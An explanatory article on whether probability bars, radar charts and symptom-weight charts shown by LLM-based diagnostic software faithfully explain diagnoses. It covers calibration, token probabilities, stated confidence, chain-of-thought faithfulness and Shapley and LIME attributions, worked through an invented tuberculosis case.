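# Charts as explanations of LLM diagnoses, and how their faithfulness is tested

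## What a diagnostic chart shows and what it would take to explain a diagnosis

Some medical software uses a large language model (LLM), a text-generating program trained on a very large body of writing, to suggest diagnoses from a description of a patient. The software often shows bar charts of the probability of each disease, and radar charts or heat maps of the weight of each symptom, beside the suggestion. Developers tend to present these charts as explanations. For example, *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) adds a heat map of symptoms against diseases to a symptom-checking chatbot so that users can see what drives each score. Such a chart can be clear and convincing and still misrepresent how the program reached its answer. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that studies how to account for the outputs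 of such programs, have developed ways to detect when this happens.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a patient has night sweats, weight loss and a cough. A doctor types these findings into an LLM-based diagnostic system, which returns two charts. A bar chart gives tuberculosis 70%, viral infection 20% and asthma 10%. A radar chart, which plots each quantity along its own spoke, shows the weights the LLM generated when the software prompted it to rate how much each finding had counted: night sweats 50, weight loss 30 and cough 20.

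The bar chart shows the doctor that the system ranked tuberculosis first for this description and gave it the number 70. She can conclude that seven in ten patients like this one have tuberculosis only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its displayed probabilities match how often its diagnoses turn out to be right. Establishing this requires comparing the probabilities with the confirmed diagnoses of many patients. The bars also add up to 100, which leaves no room for lymphoma or lung cancer, although both can cause the same complaints. The doctor cannot tell whether the system evaluated those diseases and dropped them or never had them on its list. The chart also doesn't show why the system ranked the diagnoses as it did.

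The radar chart records the weights the model wrote when asked, which were 50, 30 and 20. If those numbers described the model's behaviour, removing the night sweats from the description should change the answer more than removing the cough, and the chart contains no evidence that it would. The weights also have no unit. Fifty could mean half of the 70 points for tuberculosis, half of the gap between tuberculosis and viral infection, or nothing measurable. Because the chart covers only the three findings, it would not show the influence of anything else in the note, such as the letterhead of a tuberculosis clinic.

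### How an LLM arrives at a diagnosis

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model, M(Sₖ) is the token it produces from the text so far, and ⊕ means joining that token to the end. For the invented patient, S₀ is the case description together with the instruction to name a diagnosis, and after some number of rounds the text contains the word "tuberculosis". The loop has no separate step for weighing symptoms. Whatever weighing takes place happens inside M, in a vast number of multiplications and additions. Percentages can come out of the same loop: *CoD,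 Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (2024) gives a prompt that instructs a model to write a "confidence distribution" over candidate diseases, though plotted numbers can have other origins too.

An LLM can also give reasons for its diagnosis. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a radiology report and asked whether the patient had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and on what evidence. It answered yes and cited the abnormal appearance of the last part of the small intestine. The procedure does not guarantee that this finding produced the "yes". Atakishiyev and colleagues describe such explanations as generally after-the-fact narratives, because training rewards a model for plausible text and does not give it a record of its own calculations.

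Many systems let the model write out its reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before it answers. For the invented patient, this might read, "Night sweats and weight loss suggest a chronic infection. The cough points to the lungs, so tuberculosis is most likely." Chain-of-thought makes answers to hard problems more accurate. It can help because M does only a limited amount of calculation per token, and only the text passes from one round of the loop to the next. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person who solves a problem at a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word before each reset. The notes on the board let the person carry on, but they may leave out some of the calculations and use private abbreviations that an onlooker misreads.

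Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show the difference between recording intermediate results and explaining a computation. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first is calculated from all the earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that computes 42 this way writes down the earlier numbers because it needs them, but a reader who sees only the list has to guess the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would still compute the right answer, but every intermediate number it wrote would mislead the reader. Levy and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought helps a model produce its answer but is not a faithful explanation of how the model computed it.

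### What the drawing adds

On one common account, an explanation answers a "why" question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take this view from the philosophy of science in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists it beside others, such as the view that explanations are hypotheses linking causes to effects. In the invented case, the question is why this system put tuberculosis first for this patient. A chart can present an answer, but drawing the chart does not produce one. Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023), in *Diagrammatization*, class bar charts and heat maps among the generic formats, which can display any data that fit them. The same numbers would give the same radar chart whether they came from an experiment on the model, a textbook's list of tuberculosis symptoms, or a designer who made them up.

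A chart's format can still affect how confident readers feel, even when the scores it shows are the same. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people and a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Participants studied 20 of the program's decisions, some with a heat map of how much each word had counted, some with a bar chart of the same scores and some with no explanation. They then predicted its decisions on new sentences. People who had seen heat maps felt better able to predict the program than people who had seen bar charts, but the format had no detectable effect on how well they predicted it. With only 25 people for each type of display, the experiment could have missed a small difference in performance.

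### Faithfulness, plausibility and their neighbours

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. The radar chart is plausible to a doctor because night sweats and weight loss are textbook signs of tuberculosis, and it would be just as plausible if the model had ignored the night sweats. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated the danger with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A doctor who trusts the tuberculosis suggestion because of the radar chart is in much the same position.

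Accuracy, comprehensibility and usefulness are different again, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Property | Question about the tuberculosis display | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the weights 50, 30 and 20 reflect what produced the answer? | Experiments on the system |
| Plausibility | Do the weights convince a reader? | Readers' ratings |
| Accuracy | Does the patient have tuberculosis? | Laboratory tests and follow-up |
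| Comprehensibility | Can a reader say correctly what each chart depicts? | Questions put to readers |
| Usefulness | Do doctors decide better with the display than without it? | Comparison of their decisions |

Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional example of an explanation that is useful but unfaithful. A system highlights words in its input as a heat map. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, so they follow the system more often when it is right and perform better. But the highlighting has no connection with how the model decided, so better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

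Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a wrong prediction can also have a faithful explanation. Suppose the patient has lymphoma, but night sweats pushed the model towards a wrong diagnosis of tuberculosis. A long spoke for night sweats would faithfully show their influence, and could help the doctor catch the mistake, since lymphoma also causes night sweats. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, warn of the opposite case in medicine, where a correct answer comes with spurious reasoning.

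Expert approval of an explanation does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Expertise does affect how plausible an explanation seems. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader where a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. But the doctor has found an error in the medical reasoning, which the model may or may not have relied on. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that a response can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause the answer, so scoring the text alone cannot establish faithfulness. Testing for it requires changing an input or a reasoning step and observing the output.

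Herrewijnen and colleagues want developers to judge explanations also by whether they help people act, but hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The random heat map supports that claim despite its benefits. It helps only as long as sensible-looking maps accompany correct answers, and a user cannot tell when that stops.

### Faithful to what, and how far

No chart with three numbers can reproduce everything that happens inside an LLM. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it must depart from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs. In the invented case, three whole-number weights that add up to 100 allow 5,151 different radar charts. Each of the three findings can be present or absent, which makes eight possible patients. If the model can give each patient any whole percentage for tuberculosis, there are 101⁸, or about 10¹⁶, possible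 patterns of behaviour, so many patterns must share a chart. In one of them, night sweats might count only if the patient has also lost weight, which three separate weights cannot express. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a related general result: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

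Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness, either by model and task or by region of the input. A method might be faithful enough for adults with respiratory complaints but not for children. According to *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), people who debug a model or study it to learn about the signs of an illness want a more faithful account, while a user deciding whether to trust a prediction will generally prefer a simpler one. A simpler chart can round a measured 47 to 50 with little harm, but a chart at any level of detail is wrong if it puts night sweats first when the cough influenced the diagnosis most.

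Grading a chart's faithfulness also requires specifying what the chart is supposed to explain. That may be one prediction or the model's general behaviour, and it may involve the LLM or another part of the software. Some systems use the LLM only to pick out symptoms from the doctor's note and pass them to a separate classifier, a smaller program that outputs the probabilities. A chart of symptom weights could describe that classifier perfectly without showing the doctor that the system went wrong because the LLM misread "no weight loss" as weight loss. In Tabassum and Kaiser's chatbot, a fixed formula outside the LLM computes the confidence scores, so a display of those scores can describe the system accurately without explaining what the LLM did.

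Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish explanations that match a model's outputs from explanations that match its internal steps. This distinction helps make sense of an apparent conflict in the evidence on what models write about themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. If two patients differ only in age, and the model diagnoses heart disease in just one of them, its explanation should mention age. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics, and had other models predict the answers with and without the explanations. The explanations improved the predictions by between 11% and 37% of the maximum possible. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

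Reasoning text can thus carry information about how the model will behave even if, as Levy and colleagues argue, it is not a record of the computation. The weights 50, 30 and 20 might likewise help predict what the model would do with a patient who has no night sweats. Mayne and colleagues studied explanations in words for yes-or-no questions, so numerical weights need a separate test.

Every such test is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the available measures proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly. It also notes that the measures rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. A reviewer of the tuberculosis display therefore needs several checks, starting with the source of the plotted numbers and the methods that assign weights to findings, then removing or changing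 findings, testing the written reasoning and looking at the model's internal activity. The report then covers whether clinicians and patients understand the charts, how the charts affect diagnoses and trust, and what a display should contain given all of this.

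## Finding out where the plotted numbers come from

A reviewer can ask what produced the number behind each bar, spoke or cell in a diagnostic chart. In the invented case, the 70% for tuberculosis might come from a formula that added up points for the symptoms, from ten runs in which the model named tuberculosis seven times, or from the model simply writing "70". The developer's code and prompts (the instructions that the software sends to the LLM) usually show which of these happened.

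| Source | How the number arises | What it could be faithful to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula outside the LLM | A program adds points for matching symptoms and converts the total to a percentage | The program's ranking of the diseases | How the LLM read the patient's words |
| Token probability | The software reads off the probability that the model gave to the words of the diagnosis | The model's choice of words at that point in the text | Other names for the same disease, and the reasons for the choice |
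| Share of repeated answers | The software runs the case many times and counts the diagnoses | How much the system's answer varies | Mistakes that recur in every run |
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number when asked | The model's own reliability, if it can estimate it | Any fixed link between the number and the diagnosis |
| Attribution score | A program calculates each finding's share in an output | The dependence of that output on the finding | Every part of the software outside the calculation |

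### A percentage from a hand-written rule

Tabassum and Kaiser's chatbot lists the three most likely conditions with a confidence percentage for each, and updates them after every answer. GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, extracts the symptoms from the patient's messages and puts them into medical terms, so that "feeling hot all over" becomes "fever". A separate program compares these symptoms with stored profiles of 14 conditions, which give each symptom a fixed weight. An exact match or a synonym adds the full weight to a condition's score, and a phrase that is close in meaning adds 60% of it.

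A formula then turns the score into a percentage. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Tabassum and Kaiser give it as

C = 0.9 × [(1 − e^(−0.15S)) + min(ln(1 + n)/4, 0.5) − min(0.15N, 0.6)]

where S is the condition's accumulated score, n is the number of matched symptoms and N is the penalty for symptoms that the patient has denied. The program keeps the result between 0 and 0.95. For a condition with a score of 5, six matched symptoms and a penalty of 0.8, the three terms are 0.528, 0.486 and 0.12. They combine to 0.894, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.805, so the patient sees about 80%.

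The developers chose every constant in that calculation. If they had written 0.2 instead of 0.15 in the first term, the same patient would have seen 90%. The program also scores each condition separately, so two conditions can both get 80%. A second formula calculates confidence in the overall assessment, partly from the leading condition's margin over the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 4, this formula would give the same patient 75%.

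The first formula would give the invented patient 64% for tuberculosis if the stored profile listed night sweats, weight loss and cough, each with a weight of 1. Lymphoma and lung cancer would get no bar, because neither is among the 14 conditions.

The penalty for a denied symptom also has a sign problem. The paper defines it as −0.8 times the symptom's weight and then subtracts it from the condition's score, which raises the score. A condition with 5 points would rise to 5.8 when the patient denied one of its symptoms, though the developers presumably intended a fall to 4.2. The displayed percentage can still fall with the wrong sign, because the denial also enters the formula through N. If six symptoms match, the denial lowers the percentage from 91% to 85% with the sign as printed, or to 75% with the sign corrected.

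A screenshot in the paper shows tuberculosis dropping to 19% after a patient denies chest pain, which fits either version. It also shows viral fever rising to 27%, although the formula doesn't raise one condition's percentage when another's falls. The patient may have reported something else in the same message, or the software may differ from the paper. A reviewer would need the code to find out which.

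Each cell of the system's heat map holds a value, such as 0.75 for nausea and viral fever, which Tabassum and Kaiser describe as the symptom's influence on the condition's score. If the program fills the cells from its own arithmetic, the map can be faithful to the scoring rule. It would still omit an earlier step that affects the diagnosis, the matching of the patient's phrases to stored symptoms. When Tabassum and Kaiser raised the similarity required for a match from 0.55 to 0.75, the share of cases with the right condition in first place fell from 90% to 82%.

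GPT-4o also writes the final assessment. In the published example, it gives tuberculosis a "Confidence Level: High" and lists a positive sputum test and several symptoms as reasons. A patient therefore sees two confidence ratings in one consultation, a percentage from a rule and a phrase from a language model, and they need not agree.

Seventeen physicians in Dhaka tried the chatbot in June 2026 and rated it from 1 to 5 on 18 items. The average ratings ranged from 4.06 to 4.41. The display of the top three conditions with their confidence got 4.12, and the logic of the explanations got 4.24. Six physicians answered "yes" and eleven "possibly" when asked about its future use in healthcare. The physicians knew they were rating the researchers' own system, which may have made their ratings more generous. In any case, these ratings measure plausibility. Tabassum and Kaiser acknowledge that the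 faithfulness of the chain-of-thought "remains unverified". The researchers chose the logarithm and the exponential partly to get better-calibrated percentages, but did not compare the percentages with how often the diagnoses were right.

*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in the same way. The LLM extracts symptoms, and a knowledge graph, a stored network of links between symptoms and syndromes, determines the possible diagnoses. An animation shows users how the candidates narrow after each question. It can accurately show the matching in the graph but, like the chatbot's percentages, it begins only after the LLM has interpreted what the patient said.

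### A published radar chart

*LLM-Driven Medical Document Analysis* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a web platform that shows radar and bar charts to patients waiting for a formal diagnosis. The spokes of its radar chart are diseases, rather than symptoms as in the invented case. The platform's two charts plot the same scores, so the radar chart adds no information about why a disease scored highly.

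Kang and colleagues added a small layer to a version of Llama 3.1, an LLM from Meta. The layer converts the model's internal activity, rather than text the model writes, into one number, z, for each of 49 diseases. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts each z into a score between 0 and 1, and the software lists every disease that scores above 0.5. The chart is therefore faithful to one step of the process, because these scores determine which diseases are listed.

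It is less clear what a score of 0.6 means. The researchers trained the system on DDXPlus, a collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patients, each with a list of diseases that a doctor should consider. DDXPlus also gives a probability for each disease, but the researchers did not use these probabilities in training. The system therefore learned whether a disease belongs on the list, not whether the patient has it. For one patient, four diseases scored above 0.5 and three more scored between 0.35 and 0.5. These seven scores alone total more than 3, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing explanations for one illness, which would total at most 1.

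For the same patient, identical scores produced a radar chart with four spokes or one with seven, depending on the display cut-off. The correct list had seven diseases, and the first chart showed four of them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 added exactly the missing three. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned probabilities without being taught them. But they picked the new cut-off for a case whose answer they knew, and they did not measure calibration or test whether patients understood the charts.

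Readers also need to know where the numbers in charts of symptom weights come from. The platform in *EHR-Based Mobile and Web Platform for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction* (2024) gives doctors a bar chart of a patient's diabetes risk over different periods, together with Shapley values. A Shapley value is an attribution score that averages an input's effect over every order in which inputs could be added. These values are calculated from the prediction model, whereas the LLM in the invented case wrote the radar chart's weights itself.

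### Getting a percentage out of an LLM

Developers can get a probability from the LLM itself by reading its token probabilities, counting how often it gives each answer over repeated runs, or asking it to state a number.

The model already calculates token probabilities, so they look like the most direct choice, but they are probabilities of pieces of words. Suppose the software splits "tuberculosis" into four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and each of the others nearly 1 once the first is in place. Multiplying the four gives about 0.2, the model's probability of writing the word. Averaging them gives about 0.8, and a developer could plot either number as a bar and call it the model's probability.

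Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*. A model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a term five tokens long. It was very unsure of the first token but almost certain of each one after that, so its average confidence was 0.754.

Another token-based score is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is lower when the model gives the words higher probabilities. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* proposes using it to measure how strongly a case narrative supports a diagnosis. The four-token "tuberculosis" above has a perplexity of about 1.5, while a disease whose name is a single token with a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. The model was equally likely to write either name, but perplexity makes the longer one look much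 better supported. A ranking by perplexity can therefore partly reflect how many tokens each name is split into.

A diagnosis's probability also depends on when it is measured. If the model has already written "The cough points to the lungs, so", the word "tuberculosis" may be nearly certain to come next, even if several diagnoses were plausible before the reasoning began. A bar based on that token would show how well the diagnosis fits the text the model has already written.

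Repeated sampling avoids some of these difficulties because it counts whole answers. If the model names tuberculosis in seven runs out of ten, a 70% bar accurately shows what the system did. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of the long-run share. If that share were exactly 70%, ten runs would usually produce between five and nine tuberculosis answers. A model can also repeat a mistake. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has seen a great deal of text about flu may answer "flu" nearly every time, which hides the real uncertainty.

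Stated confidence is the easiest to obtain, since the developer only has to add a line to the prompt. *Value of Information* (2026) prints a prompt for a diagnosis and a confidence from 1 to 100, with 61 to 80 defined as "strong evidence" and 81 to 100 as "very strong evidence". Under those instructions, 70 is a grade for the strength of the evidence, and a model could follow them perfectly without its 70 meaning that seven in ten such patients have the disease. If the software adds a percent sign when it displays the 70, it changes the number's meaning.

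In 2024, *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* introduced DiagnosisGPT, an early system built around stated confidence. Its developers had GPT-4 write example consultations to train it on, with a confidence for each candidate disease. DiagnosisGPT ended a consultation with a diagnosis when the highest confidence passed a threshold.

The developers knew the right answer for each example. If GPT-4 put high confidence in a wrong disease, they told it that its analysis had not passed inspection and asked for another. This removed confident mistakes from the examples. The right diagnosis for a real patient isn't known in advance, so such mistakes can't be filtered out in the same way, and the confidence that a model learns to state from the corrected examples may not match how often it is right in a clinic.

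*Position* (2026), which argues for training LLMs to be consistent with themselves, treats stated confidence as a model's description of its own expected performance. On this view, one can check whether stated confidence is accurate by running the same question many times and comparing the answers with an outside source of truth. The paper adds that current LLMs are often overconfident, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, can make their calibration worse. Token probabilities also become less reliable after the training that adapts a model to human preferences, according to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images.

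The names of the methods can mislead a reviewer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "self-consistency" to mean the average of the confidences that the model stated in the runs that reached the most common answer. If the model answered tuberculosis in seven of ten runs and stated a confidence of 90 in each of those seven, this method would give 90, while the share of agreeing runs would give 70. "Token probability" in the same paper refers to the digits of the stated confidence, not the words of the answer. A label such as "based on self-consistency" under a bar chart therefore does not identify the calculation.

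### Calibration

Researchers can put a number on calibration, the match between the bars and how often the diagnoses are right. Suppose doctors follow up 100 patients for whom the display gave tuberculosis 70%, and tests confirm it in only 50. Those bars were 20 points too high. For another 100 patients the display gave 90%, and tests confirm tuberculosis in 85, a gap of 5 points. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the cases into groups with similar bars and averages the gaps:

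ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of cases in a group, N is the total number of cases, and an error of zero is perfect. For these 200 patients, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A bar can have a low error and still be uninformative. If 43% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a display that shows 43% for every patient has an error of zero but doesn't help distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who don't. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

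Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, came across a case much like this. They converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and used two LLMs, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, to estimate whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Physicians had established the true diagnoses by going through the charts, and the three conditions affected 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional classifier on the original figures, and another classifier on the internal activity of the LLMs. These are the calibration errors for Llama 3:

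| Source of the probability | Sepsis | Irregular heartbeat | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier, without an LLM | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Token probability of "yes" | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Classifier on the LLM's internal activity | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The token probabilities were always between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient's condition, and their AUROC averaged 0.50, the same as guessing. Token probability still has the smallest error in the table on sepsis. One third is closer to 43% than to 16% or 11%, which explains most of the pattern in that row.

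Stated confidence did hardly better, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so an error of 0.77 means that Llama 3 rated it likely in a great many patients who did not have it. The error fell to 0.01 when Gao and colleagues added each patient's sex to the description, and a risk estimate that changes so much after such a small addition should not be charted.

Both LLMs were small or early models by the standards of 2026, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The classifiers that used the LLMs' internal activity were far better calibrated than the two direct methods, which suggests that the models held useful information about the patients that was missing from their token probabilities and stated numbers. Kang and colleagues' platform derives its scores from internal activity in a broadly similar way, so it might be capable of good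 calibration, but someone would have to measure it.

Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods of estimating confidence on 583 cases with Llama 3.1 and the newer GPT-4.1. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence to the whole record, and checked whether average confidence rose along with accuracy. For GPT-4.1, asking the model for its confidence as a number gave correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 on all three sets of cases, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Using the share of the most frequent answer instead gave 0.11, 0.36 and 0.83.

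That result is weaker support for stated confidence than it looks. Each correlation is calculated from six averages, and it would be just as high if the model had always overstated its confidence by 30 points. The correlations show that GPT-4.1 became more confident as it learned more about the patients, but not whether a stated confidence of 70 meant a 70% chance of being right. On the harder task of telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, stated confidence did best on two sets of cases. It did poorly on the third, which came from medical licensing questions, and repeated sampling did best there.

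The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4.1's correlations fell to 0.27, 0.59 and 0.55 when the prompt asked for several candidate diagnoses with a confidence for each, as a bar chart of diseases requires. Evidence that a model can rate a single diagnosis well therefore doesn't show that it can rate several for a chart.

Calibration also may not carry over to new kinds of cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports tests outside medicine in which the averaged stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.18 on questions like those in training and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training reduced the errors to 0.10 and 0.18, but the gap remained wide. A hospital that wants to rely on the bars would have to check their calibration on its own patients, and do so again after changing the model or prompt.

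### Why a calibrated bar gives no reason

Suppose 70% of the patients at a tuberculosis clinic have tuberculosis, and a diagnostic system uses only the clinic's letterhead to make its estimate. It shows a 70% bar for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated in that clinic even though the system uses no symptoms. A second system might reach 70% for the invented patient by weighing night sweats, weight loss and cough. The two bars would be identical, and following up patients with 70% bars could show that both systems' bars are accurate.

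Developers can also correct calibration by changing only the display. If follow-up shows that only half of the patients with a 70% bar have tuberculosis, developers can program the display to show 50% whenever the model gives 70%. The bars become more accurate, but the model still reaches its diagnoses the same way, whether the basis for them is good or bad.

A chart can also be faithful without being calibrated. If tuberculosis came up in seven runs out of ten, a bar labelled "seven of ten runs" accurately records the system's behaviour even if most such patients turn out to have something else. Calibration is about how the bars relate to patients' illnesses, whereas an explanation of the diagnosis has to address how the patient's description relates to the system's output.

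### Showing which evidence is missing

Some developers have tried to connect the confidence to particular findings. Ren and colleagues propose a method called MedConf, in which the model first names a diagnosis. The software then retrieves medical texts about that disease, and the model lists the expected symptoms and marks each as supported, contradicted or missing, based on what the patient has said. In their example, the model diagnoses appendicitis in a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The fever counts as support, but several decisive symptoms are missing, and the confidence is 30.

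On one set of cases with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. A doctor can also check its list against the patient's account, for example to see whether the patient really mentioned a fever. But the model writes the final number itself after reading the list, with instructions to consider how many symptoms have support and how important they are. No formula calculates the 30 from the marks, so it is still stated confidence. A chart that placed it beneath a column of ticks and crosses would wrongly suggest that the software had added them up. The list also comes after the diagnosis, so it can show how well appendicitis fits the patient but not what led the model to that diagnosis.

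*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfiDx, a system that, instead of giving a percentage, states that the evidence is insufficient and names the diagnostic criterion that the patient's notes fail to meet. For the invented patient, it might report that there is no sputum test. A doctor can confirm this from the notes in seconds, but would need the outcomes of many patients to check a 70% bar.

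Zhou and colleagues built ConfiDx by training four open LLMs on about 17,000 hospital notes annotated using diagnostic criteria. On other notes from the same source, the trained models scored between 0.59 and 0.66 for recognising uncertainty, while the best of the original models scored 0.06. The average score was 0.47 for diseases absent from the training notes. Experts working with ConfiDx did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty than experts working alone, and 26% better at explaining it.

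ConfiDx was much weaker at identifying what evidence was missing. Its explanations of uncertainty scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on an automatic measure, up from an average of 0.02 before training. It may therefore be right that a diagnosis is uncertain but name the wrong missing test, so a doctor should check the stated gap before ordering a test to fill it.

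## Charts that show how much each symptom or finding counted

Software can calculate the weights in a symptom chart by experimenting on the model instead of asking it to write them. In medicine, these calculated weights, called attribution scores, often come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 models that predict or detect infections after surgery. Forty of these were too complex to read directly and relied on a separate explanation method. The most common pairing, used for 18 models, was SHAP with a model that combines many simpler ones.

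### Shapley values for the invented patient

Suppose the software removes findings from the invented patient's description in every possible combination and records the probability of tuberculosis each time.

| Findings left in the description | Without cough | With cough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither night sweats nor weight loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Night sweats only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight loss only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
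| Night sweats and weight loss | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Either night sweats or weight loss is enough to raise the probability to 0.7. The other then adds nothing, and the cough never matters.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The method adds the findings to the description one at a time and credits each with the resulting rise in probability. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all orders. Three findings can be added in six orders. Night sweats raise the probability by 0.5 in the three orders where they come before weight loss and add nothing in the other three, so their average credit is 0.25. Weight loss also gets 0.25, and the cough gets 0.

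The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of findings, S runs over every set of findings that leaves out finding i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's output when the description contains only S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. For night sweats, S can be empty, the cough, weight loss, or both of these, which gives

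1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.25

The three values add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.7 and the baseline of 0.2, which is the output with none of the findings present. The bars show only how the findings move the output from that baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, a missing input gets a score of zero, and a finding's score never falls when the model changes so that the finding contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

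As shares of 100, the Shapley values are 50, 50 and 0, while the model's stated weights are 50, 30 and 20. A doctor who reads the radar chart would conclude that the cough supported the diagnosis, and might doubt the diagnosis if the cough turned out to come from a new blood-pressure drug. The Shapley chart would correctly show her that the cough made no difference to the model and that weight loss counted as much as night sweats.

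She could still misread the Shapley chart by taking the 0.25 bar for night sweats to mean that the probability would fall to 0.45 without them. The table shows that it would stay at 0.7. A model in which each finding adds 0.25 on its own would produce the same bars, and so would one in which the probability stays at 0.2 unless both findings are present. For a patient with night sweats but no weight loss, the three models would give probabilities of 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2, respectively.

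Removing one finding at a time is simpler, but it fails when findings can substitute for each other. For the invented patient, it gives every finding 0, so the chart would have no bars. If the model needed both night sweats and weight loss, each would get 0.5, and the bars would add up to twice the actual rise. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares this approach with Shapley values.

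### Local approximations, gradients and attention

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one patient. The software generates variations on the description and records the model's output for each. It then looks for a weighted sum of the findings, g, that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where z is a variation, f(z) is the model's output, π(z) is larger for variations that resemble the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the sum short. The coefficients of g become the bars.

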